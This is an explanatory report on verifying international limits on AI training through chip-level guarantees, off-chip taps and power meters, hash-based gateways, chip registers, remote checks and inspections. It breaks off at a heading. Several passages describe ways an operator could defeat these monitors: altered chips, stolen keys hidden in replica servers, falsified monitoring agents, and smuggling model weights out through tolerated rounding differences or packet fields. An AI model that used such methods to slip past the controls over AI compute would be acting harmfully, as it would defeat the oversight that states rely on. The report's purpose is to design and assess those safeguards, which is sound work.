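A rival state would want to know that the guarantee processor contained no hidden functions. Because the processor is much smaller and simpler than an AI chip, its makers could publish the full design, and inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen processors. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result. A guarantee processor could repeat a fraction of the AI chip's calculations to test whether the chip reported its work accurately. Petrie and Aarne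 envisage a processor with about 1/192 of the power of a Blackwell chip.

The enclosure may be harder to build than the processor. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest physical security rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM model. An enclosure for AI chips would have to be larger and let out much more heat.

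Even a perfect guarantee processor could not detect why someone wanted a result. For example, searching a program for security flaws involves the same computation whether the operator plans to fix or exploit them.

### Would flexHEG make inspectors unnecessary?

Early advocates hoped that chips themselves could show or limit what they are used for. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, claimed that the technology would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and "even human inspections". But Petrie and colleagues list on-site inspections among the methods that could make up for flexHEG's limitations, and they expect the first versions to rely heavily on locks, seals and cameras.

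Ansari argues that seals and other tamper evidence may be enough even against a state, because opening and altering thousands of chips one by one would cost too much. But by the calculation above, an operator needs only 317 H100s for a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and 32 to perform 10²⁴. A state laboratory might well be able to alter that many. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of 317 damaged enclosures among 100,000, inspectors would again have to sample about 725, and they would have to recognize the damage. Ansari considers a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from a state, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

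### What is ready now

Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some appear at more than one level, because a simple version is ready before a secure one. The main entries are:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection; cloud companies' usage records; power monitoring; recognizing training at cooperative sites; export controls |
| Near-term: needs engineering, not new science | Location checks by software; chip registries; attestation with today's commercial features |
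| Needs research and development | On-chip metering; signed evidence of workloads; replay of training; flexHEG; licenses and off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative | Limits on links built into chips; training runs that start only when several parties sign |

The mechanisms in the top row need no new hardware on the chip. Inspectors could start work now, but they would have to rely on power readings and records kept by the operator or its cloud company for evidence of use. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are mostly the least developed, with physical inspection among the few exceptions.

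Most of these mechanisms also target training, but some future rules may cover how companies run finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists 20 mechanisms for such rules and finds that 12 have a close counterpart in Ansari's list. Some would depend directly on the hardware. For example, a rule that a model may run only in certain countries requires knowing where the chips are.

### Replacing the chips already installed

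The strongest versions of metering, licensing and flexHEG need new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a guarantee processor to all leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones went on sale. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if chipmakers started work in late 2026, it would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

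The flexHEG memo set a target of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, and Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data center construction. They mention an existing prototype that measures a chip's power use. But in April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet manufactured the full flexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks.

The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years also depends on rapid growth in the world's AI computing power. If that power doubled every year, chips sold before the change would make up only an eighth of the total three years later. With slower growth, their share would be larger. Share is also the wrong measure for a rule that sets a fixed limit on computing power, because old chips do not slow down as newer ones arrive. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also warns that older chips would keep running for years with few guarantees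 or none.

Some protection could be added to chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server, or replacing the network card, which handles traffic between servers and can be built by companies other than the chip maker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favors a secured processor beside the chip in the near term, because rival states could agree on one small processor more easily than on a redesign of every AI chip. But an operator could disconnect an added part more easily than one built into the chip, so inspectors would have to seal the part and the chip together and check the seals when they returned.

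## What if the verifier does not trust the chip?

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the training of large models, and a Chinese company holds 8,000 Nvidia chips. American officials may worry that the company has altered the chips to send false reports. Chinese officials may worry that Nvidia, under pressure from Washington, has built in a hidden function that leaks the company's models or shuts the chips down. If the company uses Chinese chips instead, the United States has a harder problem, because the designer, the factory and the operator could work together to deceive it.

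Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand a determined state. Their working paper for RAND, a US research institute, is titled *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. They point out that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel module for protecting keys, and that in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's similar technologies. Chip makers also have commercial reasons to put speed before security. If a flaw were found in the circuits, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

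Looking for hidden functions is also hard. Inspectors could strip a random sample of chips layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. They would then have to confirm that the circuits match the published design and that the design itself contains no hidden functions. A modern chip may have up to 100 layers, and the examination destroys it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey that concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could, for example, alter the chemical impurities that make a transistor work.

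### Watching the chips from outside

A verifier that does not trust the AI chips can instead monitor them with separate equipment. This equipment can be much simpler than an AI chip, and both sides can examine it before installation.

A network tap records a sample of the data passing between servers. Ideally, taps would cover every link between individual chips, but those links carry terabytes per second over proprietary connections, and engineers would have to redesign the links to fit the taps. Links between servers are easier to tap because they carry around 100 gigabytes per second and follow more open standards. But a tap that recorded everything on such a link would fill a 1-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it has to sample. A tap between servers would also miss the data that the eight chips inside a server send one another.

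Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. They give an estimate of a chip's activity that doesn't depend on anything the chip reports, but they can't show which model it is training.

The third piece of equipment is a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that re-runs samples of the operator's declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and run the machines while the operator controls the room. The operator would block radio signals, search staff as they leave and watch every cable. The operator could then send in its models and data, knowing that only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out.

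To repeat a job exactly, the verifier may need the same kind of chip that the operator used, which the other side may have made. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using such chips without trusting them, by controlling what information reaches them. A small device that the verifier trusts could give the chip a question, withhold the operator's declared answer, and then compare that answer with the chip's. A rigged chip couldn't then simply copy the operator's answer. But the operator's and verifier's chips could still share a hidden flaw that makes them give the same false answer to certain questions. As a further check, Baker and colleagues would have the operator convert its program to run on the verifier's own hardware.

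### Do the chip-hours add up?

Power meters can show how many hours the chips were running. The verifier can compare this figure with the time that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

where utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on the job. Baker and colleagues would have the trusted cluster check the declared FLOP first.

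In a 30-day month, the company's 8,000 chips run for 5.76 million chip-hours. Suppose it declares 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of approved work. An H100 at 40 percent utilization performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the declared work would account for all 5.76 million chip-hours. But if the company's engineers had reached 45 percent without telling the verifier, the same work would have taken only 5.12 million. The company could have used the other 640,000 chip-hours for about 10²⁴ FLOP of secret training, which is the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

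The verifier could assume 45 percent to be safe. An honest company that reached only 40 percent then could not explain 11 percent of its chip-hours. At a site with 100,000 chips, that 11 percent would be enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month.

Better measurements would narrow the gap. The verifier could estimate the number of operations directly from power use, although the power needed for each operation varies with the type of calculation, the chip's temperature and how much data it moves. Weather also has an effect. When Meta trained Llama 3, the chips' speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. The verifier could also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce, which might reveal a change that made the job more efficient. Nobody yet knows how well an operator could fake the pattern.

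Baker and colleagues accept that outside measurements will always be imprecise. They designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they think sensors would probably miss smaller violations.

### A check from recorded data to verdict

Nobody has a reliable method for showing, from a sample of the traffic that taps collect inside a cluster, that the cluster ran only the job its operator declared. Cankaya and colleagues propose the easier task of accounting for everything that enters or leaves the data center. An operator that secretly trains a prohibited model will usually want to get the model or its answers out.

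Their design puts a gateway on every connection to the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of each group of packets, the small parcels in which networks send data, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Suppose that each packet carries one token of a chatbot's answer and the gateway hashes 150 packets at a time. One check would go like this:

1. Two customers ask questions, and the model answers with 120 tokens and 70 tokens. The gateway hashes a group that contains the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second.
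2. The verifier receives the hash. The operator stores the questions, the answers and a note of which packets belong to that hash.
3. Months later, the verifier picks the hash at random and asks the operator to explain it.
4. The operator sends the two questions, the stored answers and the model to the trusted cluster.
5. The cluster runs the model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them.
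6. If the new hash matches the old one, the declared work explains that traffic, and the cluster reports a pass. If it doesn't, the verifier asks whether a fault could be to blame and, if necessary, investigates.

The number of checks would be large but manageable. In the paper's worst case, a cluster of 100,000 chips sends out 40 gigabytes per second. At that rate, the operator could send out a 1-terabyte model in 25 seconds, and the model would make up less than a millionth of a year's traffic. If the operator disguised it as ordinary answers, the verifier would have to check about 3.8 million hashes for a 95 percent chance of sampling any of it. Each hash covers only 150 tokens, so regenerating all the sampled tokens would take about 80 chip-hours at the paper's assumed speed of 2,000 tokens per second per chip, plus the time to process the questions.

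Storage is affordable too. The operator would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, under 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. They expect grouping and compressing the data to reduce this greatly.

### How the gateway works without a trusted chip

The operator needs to know that the verifier's equipment sends out only hashes. An optical splitter, which is passive and has no processor, therefore gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can compute the same hashes and compare them with the ones the equipment sends out. Each side has to trust its own processors, and both can inspect the splitters.

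The verifier needs to know that the operator isn't hiding messages in the traffic. The operator could encode them in packet header fields that can hold arbitrary numbers, or in the gaps between packets. To prevent this, the gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To stop either side from choosing the random numbers, each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two.

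Hashes can leak secrets if they cover too little data. A language model has a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens, so a verifier that received a separate hash of each token could compute every possible hash in advance and look up which token it came from. Hashing about 100 packets together makes this impractical.

The largest remaining leak is in the answers themselves. As with replayed training, a check has to tolerate small rounding differences, and an operator could choose among the tolerated answers to spell out a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a busy site with 200,000 chips could send out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days, and the company with 8,000 chips could do so in about two months. Making the chips produce exactly the same answer every time would fix this, and the paper reports that DeepSeek released software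 in April 2026 that does so, supposedly with little loss of speed.

The gateway also gives no information about computers the operator has not declared, and it works only if the operator has no other way to send data out, such as a hidden radio or an employee with a drive. It would miss a secret job whose result is very short or never leaves the building, though the power accounts described above might catch such a job if it were large enough.

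The design also hasn't been tested on hardware. The paper's simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, but the worst case would require about 320 gigabits per second. Stock exchanges and military networks already use commercial equipment that works at such speeds, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Six layers of verification

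Baker and colleagues would not rely on any one of these methods. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | What it rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Chips that log and sign their own work | The verifier may not trust the designer, and flaws may be permanent |
| Network taps | Records of data passing between chips or servers | Nobody has a complete method for checking the records |
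| Analog sensors | Power and other readings, plus re-runs of declared work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees who report violations | The operator may use a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Employees who reveal violations under questioning | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

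To work alone, a layer must let the verifier check four things: whether the operator did the work it declared, whether that work follows the rules, whether the declared data centers did anything else, and whether there are any undeclared data centers. An operator that wants to cheat will do so wherever the check is least reliable.

Taps and sensors can't answer the last question, because verifiers can't install them in a building they don't know about. Baker and colleagues therefore add other measures to those layers, such as tracking chips from the factory onward or sealing them in servers that block prohibited work. The two layers also overlap more than the table suggests, because both may send their data to the same trusted cluster for analysis. An operator that compromised the cluster could defeat both.

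The layers that depend on staff fail for different reasons. Secrets are harder to keep when many people know them, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each of 100 people involved in a violation had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent, compared with 18 percent if ten people were involved. An agreement could protect informants by requiring the operator to send staff regularly to an office the verifier controls, so that a visit would not look suspicious. As AI does more of the work of developing AI, fewer people may know about a violation.

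Baker and colleagues think the three layers based on staff and intelligence could give some assurance with little preparation. They expect states to be able to evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend pilot projects first, then test attacks by expert teams, then manufacturing. Funding has been small for that task. Funders granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024 and expected to give another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

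### Could states do this with existing technology?

A large study led by the University of Oxford is more definite about time. In 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, found that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. They based this on four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to cover small sites too.
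- Better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

The finding is less encouraging for rules on training than it sounds, because the agreements that states could verify today mostly involve sharing knowledge or chips, or pooling resources for a common project. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute, and could do so only after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even then.

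Their scheme for data centers resembles the off-chip methods above. States would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centers and build another data center, one that both sides verify, to run confidential tests. The four assumptions make the technical and political task harder, but the five-year estimate also assumes that governments will pay for the work and let one another's equipment in.

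### On the chip or beside it?

Neither approach is better in every respect.

| | On the chip | Outside the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already in use | Firmware can add some features, but insecure chips may need replacing | Operators can add meters and server-level taps |
| Precision | Can record the code and data directly | Has to infer activity from traffic or power |
| Secrecy | The chip can release only a signed result, if both sides trust it | Taps may see raw data, so the operator has to control what leaves them |
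| Cost | $120 billion to replace four million H100s | Up to one device per chip, plus trusted clusters |
| Work for inspectors | Examine a sample of chips for tampering | Install the devices, guard them and look for ways around them |

For an agreement in the next few years, off-chip verification looks more practical because it can cover chips that operators already own. It can also start cheaply. The company with 8,000 chips could begin with 250 power meters, one per rack, and accept a larger margin of error. On-chip features could take over some of the verification later if designers made them secure enough.

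Inspectors have more to do on the off-chip route, however. They have to confirm that every cable passes through a tap and that no hidden power line or generator supplies the chips. They also have to check the seals on the equipment, and cameras can help between visits. The operator has to inspect the monitoring devices too, because a tap would be a good place to hide spying hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator scan the devices and take apart a random sample. If the operator doesn't want the devices connected to an outside network, inspectors can read their records on site.

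The sampling formula for missing chips also applies to seals. To perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at full rated speed, the company would have to break the seals on about 40 of its 1,000 servers. If the damage shows, inspectors who check about 70 seals would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one broken seal. To perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the company would need only four servers, and inspectors would have to check about 530 seals for the same chance.

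## How would inspections and remote checks work together?

A hybrid regime starts with a register of which chips exist, who holds them and where they should be, because inspectors reading serial numbers and servers timing chips' replies both need a record to check their results against. The verifier then runs frequent remote checks against the register, sorts the alarms, and sends inspectors to unexplained cases and a random sample of the rest. The regime also needs rules for chips that break. No single proposal sets out the whole procedure, but several describe parts of it in detail.

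### Registering the chips

New chips are easiest to register at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the number of plants that make the most advanced AI chips at fewer than 20. The maker already has each chip's serial number and public key, so it would only have to add the buyer and destination.

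Inspectors have to register chips that are already in use on site. They would have each chip sign a random number offline, then record its serial number, key and rack together. Later remote checks of that key could then be matched to a chip that an inspector has seen. At ten minutes a chip, registering 100,000 chips would take eight people about a year. It would take inspectors much less time if operators registered their own chips and inspectors repeated the work for a random sample.

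The register soon goes out of date unless operators report changes. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, also from MIRI, would give each state 120 days to submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, listing the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and the connections between them. The state would then update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, wait for approval, and let inspectors watch the move. With that notice, the verifier would know why the chips had stopped responding and where they should respond from next.

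A register is harder to keep under export controls, because many chips pass through server builders and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald would like a BIS register to include resales in third countries, but doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate. They also suggest following a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. They rate this method's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents, but it covers the weeks in transit when a chip can't respond to remote checks.

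### From a missed reply to a visit

Once a chip is on the register, a landmark server near the site requests a signed reply from it every day and checks that the reply arrives within the site's time limit. Avellar and Grunewald describe such checks as a continuous first line of detection, but in their implementation steps, BIS would only occasionally ask exporters or users to start a check. A diversion could then go unnoticed until the next request, so early warning requires checks that run automatically.

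Chips that lack the necessary firmware can't take part. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline the update, and they suggest bundling it with security patches that owners want. This would probably work better on companies than on states.

Some failed checks should worry the verifier more than others. If every chip at a site stops replying in the same minute, the most likely cause is a power cut or a network fault. A valid signature with unexpected measurements may be due to a repair or old firmware. If a chip that has replied in 2 milliseconds for a year now takes 40, the link could be congested, so the server should try again when traffic is lighter. If one chip stops replying while nearby chips still reply, the verifier can check the records for a repair.

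The operator then gets a few days to explain whatever remains. Before sending inspectors, the verifier could ask an employee to show the chip on video or ask the operator to send it in. A refusal could itself count as a violation, as Baker and colleagues note, or it could create a presumption of a more serious one, as it does in nuclear nonproliferation.

Inspectors should also examine some chips that have answered every remote check correctly. A decoy with a stolen key would also answer correctly, so inspectors would never examine it if they visited only in response to alarms.

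Broken chips need their own procedure, because the simplest way to explain a missing chip is to say that it failed and was thrown away. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. The draft also bars owners from destroying chips unsupervised, or salvaging and selling the parts without permission. Under export controls, where operators often return failed chips to the supplier, the supplier could confirm that it received the right one. In either case, the replacement goes on the register before it is installed.

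### Which method catches what

| Case | Register | Daily remote check | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip moved | Gives the place where it should be | Detects it within days, because the reply is late or missing | Detects it at the next visit, if the chip is in the sample |
| Chip switched off | Gives any reported repair or storage | Detects the silence but not the reason | Settles whether the chip is still there |
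| Replica installed | No help | Detects it, because the replica has no key | Detects it if inspectors test the hardware, but probably not from labels |
| Key stolen, decoy replies | No help | Misses it | Detects it if inspectors examine the chip itself |
| Chip never declared | Helps only if the maker's sales records include the chip | Misses it | Misses it, unless the chip is at a site that inspectors visit |

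The two methods work well together in the first three cases, because the remote check detects the problem early and identifies the chip, and the inspector then finds out what happened to it. If a key is stolen, the regime depends almost entirely on how carefully inspectors look. Undeclared chips require other methods.

### A fleet of 100,000 chips

An invented example can show how much the combination gains. All of these figures are assumptions except the replacement rate:

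- The fleet has 100,000 H100s, with 5,000 at each of 20 sites.
- Smugglers divert 500 of them.
- Inspectors visit each site once a year without warning, check 60 chips in 60 different servers, and always recognize a missing or fake chip.
- A landmark server checks every chip once a day. On any day, 1 percent of honest chips fail to reply. These outages last two days on average, and long ones are rare (the lengths follow an exponential distribution).
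- Operators replace 0.45 percent of the chips a year, the rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite for one American fleet. That makes 450 replacements a year.

Suppose first that all 500 chips leave one site in a single night. They are a tenth of the chips there, so inspectors who check 60 will almost certainly find at least one missing. But the inspectors arrive six months later on average, and by then the chips could have performed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Daily remote checks would show the number of chips that fail to respond rising overnight from about 50 to 550. The operator may blame a power fault, but an inspector can be there within days.

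Careful smugglers would take the chips slowly, perhaps 25 from each site over a year. One silent chip every two weeks doesn't stand out among 50, so the verifier has to track each chip separately and decide how long to wait before raising an alarm. Ordinary outages would set off about 110,000 alarms a year if the verifier waited one day, 5,500 if it waited seven days, and 170 if it waited fourteen. Real data centers probably have more long outages than this estimate assumes, for example during building work, so 170 is probably too low.

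With a 14-day wait, the 450 replaced chips would bring the total to about 620 false alarms a year, or 12 a week across the 20 sites.

| | Yearly visits only | Daily checks, alarm after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chips from one site in one night | Found after 6 months on average | Obvious the next day |
| 500 chips over a year, 25 from each site | Even chance of finding the first one within about 6 months | Each chip raises an alarm 14 days after it leaves |
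| False alarms a year | About 5, from chips replaced since the last visit | About 620 |

When an alarm is raised for a diverted chip, the operator can't show the chip, so it will probably claim that the chip broke. If the operator could scrap chips unsupervised, the fleet would report 950 replacements in the year instead of 450. The higher number would be suspicious but not proof of diversion, because nobody knows the normal failure rate precisely. The 0.45 percent estimate comes from the American fleet of 1,056 chips, where it amounts to only about five failures a year. Five failures in one year would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.1 percent, or 150 to 1,100 chips in a fleet of 100,000. Since 950 falls within that range, the verifier has to see the broken chips.

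This adds to the inspectors' work. Yearly visits alone involve inspecting 1,200 chips, which takes about 200 hours at ten minutes each. Inspecting every chip behind the 620 false alarms would take another 100 hours. But the random sample could be smaller, because its main remaining purpose would be to find decoys with stolen keys. If all 500 diverted chips had been replaced by such decoys, a sample of about 600 chips from the whole fleet would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one decoy. Inspectors would then check about 1,220 chips in total, almost the same as with yearly visits alone, and the verifier would learn of most diversions within two weeks instead of six months.

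### When both checks fail together

It is tempting to multiply the two methods' chances of missing a diversion. If remote checks miss 10 percent of diversions and inspections miss 5 percent, the chance that both miss would be

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that diversions missed by the remote checks are no more likely than others to be missed by the inspectors. A stolen key can break that assumption. Suppose a smuggler copies a chip's key into a small computer and hides the computer in a replica server in the rack. The replica passes every remote check. It also passes inspection if the inspectors only read the label and ask for a signature. Unplugging the network cables doesn't change this, because the key is inside the replica.

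If smugglers do this in a share *s* of all diversions, and the other figures hold for the rest, then

chance that both miss = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.10 × 0.05

If *s* is 2 percent, the result is about 2.5 percent, five times the first estimate. If *s* is 10 percent, the result is above 10 percent, almost all of it from stolen keys.

Inspectors can restore most of the independence by using a test that doesn't rely on the key. They could open the server and examine the chip, compare its hardware fingerprint with the one on record, or give the disconnected machine a large calculation that only a real H100 could finish in time. If such a test missed 5 percent of the replicas and *s* were 2 percent, the chance that both methods miss would fall back to about 0.6 percent.

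The register is another weakness that remote checks and inspections share. If someone at the maker or the verifier deleted 500 entries, those chips would disappear from both the remote checks and the inspectors' sample. Keeping copies with several organizations and comparing them would make this harder. Baker and colleagues call their six layers only "largely independent" and say researchers have paid too little attention to how mechanisms combine and whether one may create a vulnerability in another.

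### Three designs

The three most detailed designs give inspectors and remote checks quite different roles, mainly because they assume different cheats.

Avellar and Grunewald's design for export controls is the cheapest. Timing checks run first, video inspections periodically confirm the results, and inspectors visit only high-risk exports or places where something looks wrong. The design is for a small agency that wants to stop smugglers, and Avellar and Grunewald argue that a method is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some people can still evade it. The design is weakest against stolen keys, because a buyer that BIS considers low-risk and whose chips reply perfectly might never get a visit. Asking buyers to return randomly chosen chips, which Avellar and Grunewald also propose, could fill that gap, because trained staff would examine chips that had shown no sign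 of a problem.

Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars, and they would start with inspectors. States would declare their data centers, and inspectors would count the chips and check a random sample. If visits were too infrequent to catch chips leaving, the inspectors would install cameras pointed at the chips and jointly monitor everything that passes through the doors, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile plants. Scher and Thiergart expected all of this to be technically feasible within two years, and most of it within one. They argue more generally that a verifier can often make up for missing technology with more access.

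In November 2024, they thought that location checks by the chips were at least two years away, mainly because nobody knew how well current chips protect their keys. A year later, Scher and colleagues wrote that they knew of no significant progress toward secure on-chip mechanisms and that two to five more years still seemed the best estimate. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on people, cameras and seals, with the chips' replies as a useful extra.

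Article VII of the MIRI draft agreement is the strictest of the three. It requires continuous on-site verification, which may include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, and re-runs of declared work. Inspectors would be more or less resident at the site. The draft's commentary cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two inspectors permanently at each commercial nuclear power plant. At that rate, the 20 sites in the example would need 40 inspectors.

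Under Article VII, if the treaty's technical body decided that the available methods could not give enough assurance about some chips, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors or approved equipment would continually confirm that they stayed off. The operator therefore bears the consequences of uncertainty, whereas in Avellar and Grunewald's design the verifier does, because chips keep running while it investigates. Switching off the whole example fleet would idle about $3 billion worth of chips. That risk would give operators a strong reason to help develop better verification, but it would also give states a strong reason not to sign.

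Switching chips off has the advantage that inspectors can verify it with simple equipment. A power meter is enough to show that a hall full of AI chips isn't computing anything, but the verifier also needs seals and cameras to make sure nobody removes the chips.

The draft makes an exception for facilities that are sensitive for national security, which might have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This could matter a great deal, because a rival would worry most about those sites, and the automated checks are the part of the regime that Scher and colleagues trust least. They defend the exception as a way to make the agreement more acceptable, but concede that it could hurt the agreement if states saw it as unfair.

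### Chips and sites that nobody declared

All three designs could work perfectly on registered chips and still miss a secret program, as the IAEA's inspections once did in Iraq. The agency then adopted a "state-level approach", in which it looks beyond declared facilities, partly by using other governments' intelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, states gave the IAEA satellite images and documents about undeclared enrichment in Iran, and intelligence also led the agency to demand a special inspection in North Korea.

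For AI chips, the gap may already be large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed regimes and finds that most of their measures concern chips already under control, while fewer deal with finding the others. It cites data from Epoch AI, a research organization that could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as in the example fleet. An owner that Epoch can't name isn't necessarily hiding anything, but someone could hide a large number of chips among that million.

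How easily outsiders could find a hidden data center depends on its size.

| H100s at the site | Power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large power lines and substations | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
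| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-meter container | 290 days |

The times assume 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with 10,000 chips or more if the owner doesn't try to hide them. Such a site fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and few American commercial buildings that small have a cooling tower, so a tower is a clue. Sites with fewer chips are much harder to detect. In the one test they rely on, software searching satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited to this test and that intelligence agencies may do better. A state that concealed its data center might hide 10,000 chips or more.

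The third row is therefore the worrying one. A site with 1,000 chips could finish a prohibited training run in a month, and it would look like many other buildings from the air.

Scher and colleagues nevertheless want all clusters above 10,000 H100s monitored on the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, and those above 100 by the hundredth. They would rely less on satellites than on national authorities, which can demand reports from owners, obtain sales records, and question the technicians who build data centers. This should work against a company that wants to hide its chips. It is much less reassuring if the government is hiding them, because the government would also be running the search.

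The most promising way to limit the problem is to monitor the factories. Article VI of the draft would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until it was installed at a declared site, and would halt production at plants where tracking wasn't possible. Few enough companies control the supply chain to make this feasible. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the specialized memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. China is building its own supply chain, so the monitors would have to work there too. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because newer training methods may let several small sites be used together as one large one.

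Factory monitoring doesn't cover chips already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. But if no new chips can escape monitoring, investigators are looking for a fixed stock that slowly wears out. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, in that case, the search is needed only when the agreement begins.

To find the existing stock, the draft relies on intelligence agencies, informers and challenge inspections of suspected sites. It would protect informers and offer them asylum. The host state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. If inspectors found an unregistered chip, they could have it sign a random number and look up its key in the maker's records. This would identify the first buyer and perhaps lead them to other missing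 chips from the same order.

Each state would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and each inspection would need the consensus of the agreement's Executive Council. The Council's only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The draft also provides for each country to run its own intelligence effort without the other's consent.

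## What is already in use under US export controls?

Parts of a hybrid regime for AI chips now exist, but nobody operates a complete one. Nvidia runs a remote monitoring service, has told some foreign customers they must use it, and visits sites to check whether its chips are still there. Congress is close to legally requiring some form of tracking. Since November 2026, the Commerce Department has also restricted who may rent computing power from exported chips, and location checks can't reveal who is renting it.

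### What Nvidia's software collects

Nvidia announced the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as software that customers could choose to install. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) describes it as a location tracker and notes Nvidia's assurance that it contains no "kill switch" for turning chips off remotely. The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge.

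Nvidia presents its monitoring software mainly as a tool for running a data center well. The operator installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background, on each server. The agent reads the chips' power use and temperature, how busy they are, the state of the links between them, and any errors that suggest a part is failing. It sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud service, which shows them to the operator on a dashboard. The agent can't change the server's settings, and its source code is public, so an operator can check what data it sends.

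The service also runs attestation once a day, or whenever the operator asks, and shows whether each chip passed. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, but runs attestation only on the last two.

The gap matters because Hopper includes the H100 and H200. Without a signature, the service has to rely on what the agent reports, and the agent runs on a server that the operator controls. An operator that had secretly sold 400 H100s could probably alter the agent to report 400 healthy chips with believable temperatures. If the missing chips were Blackwells, the altered agent would also need 400 valid signatures every day, so the operator would have to steal the chips' keys or stay connected to the chips.

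### How it locates a chip, and who is told

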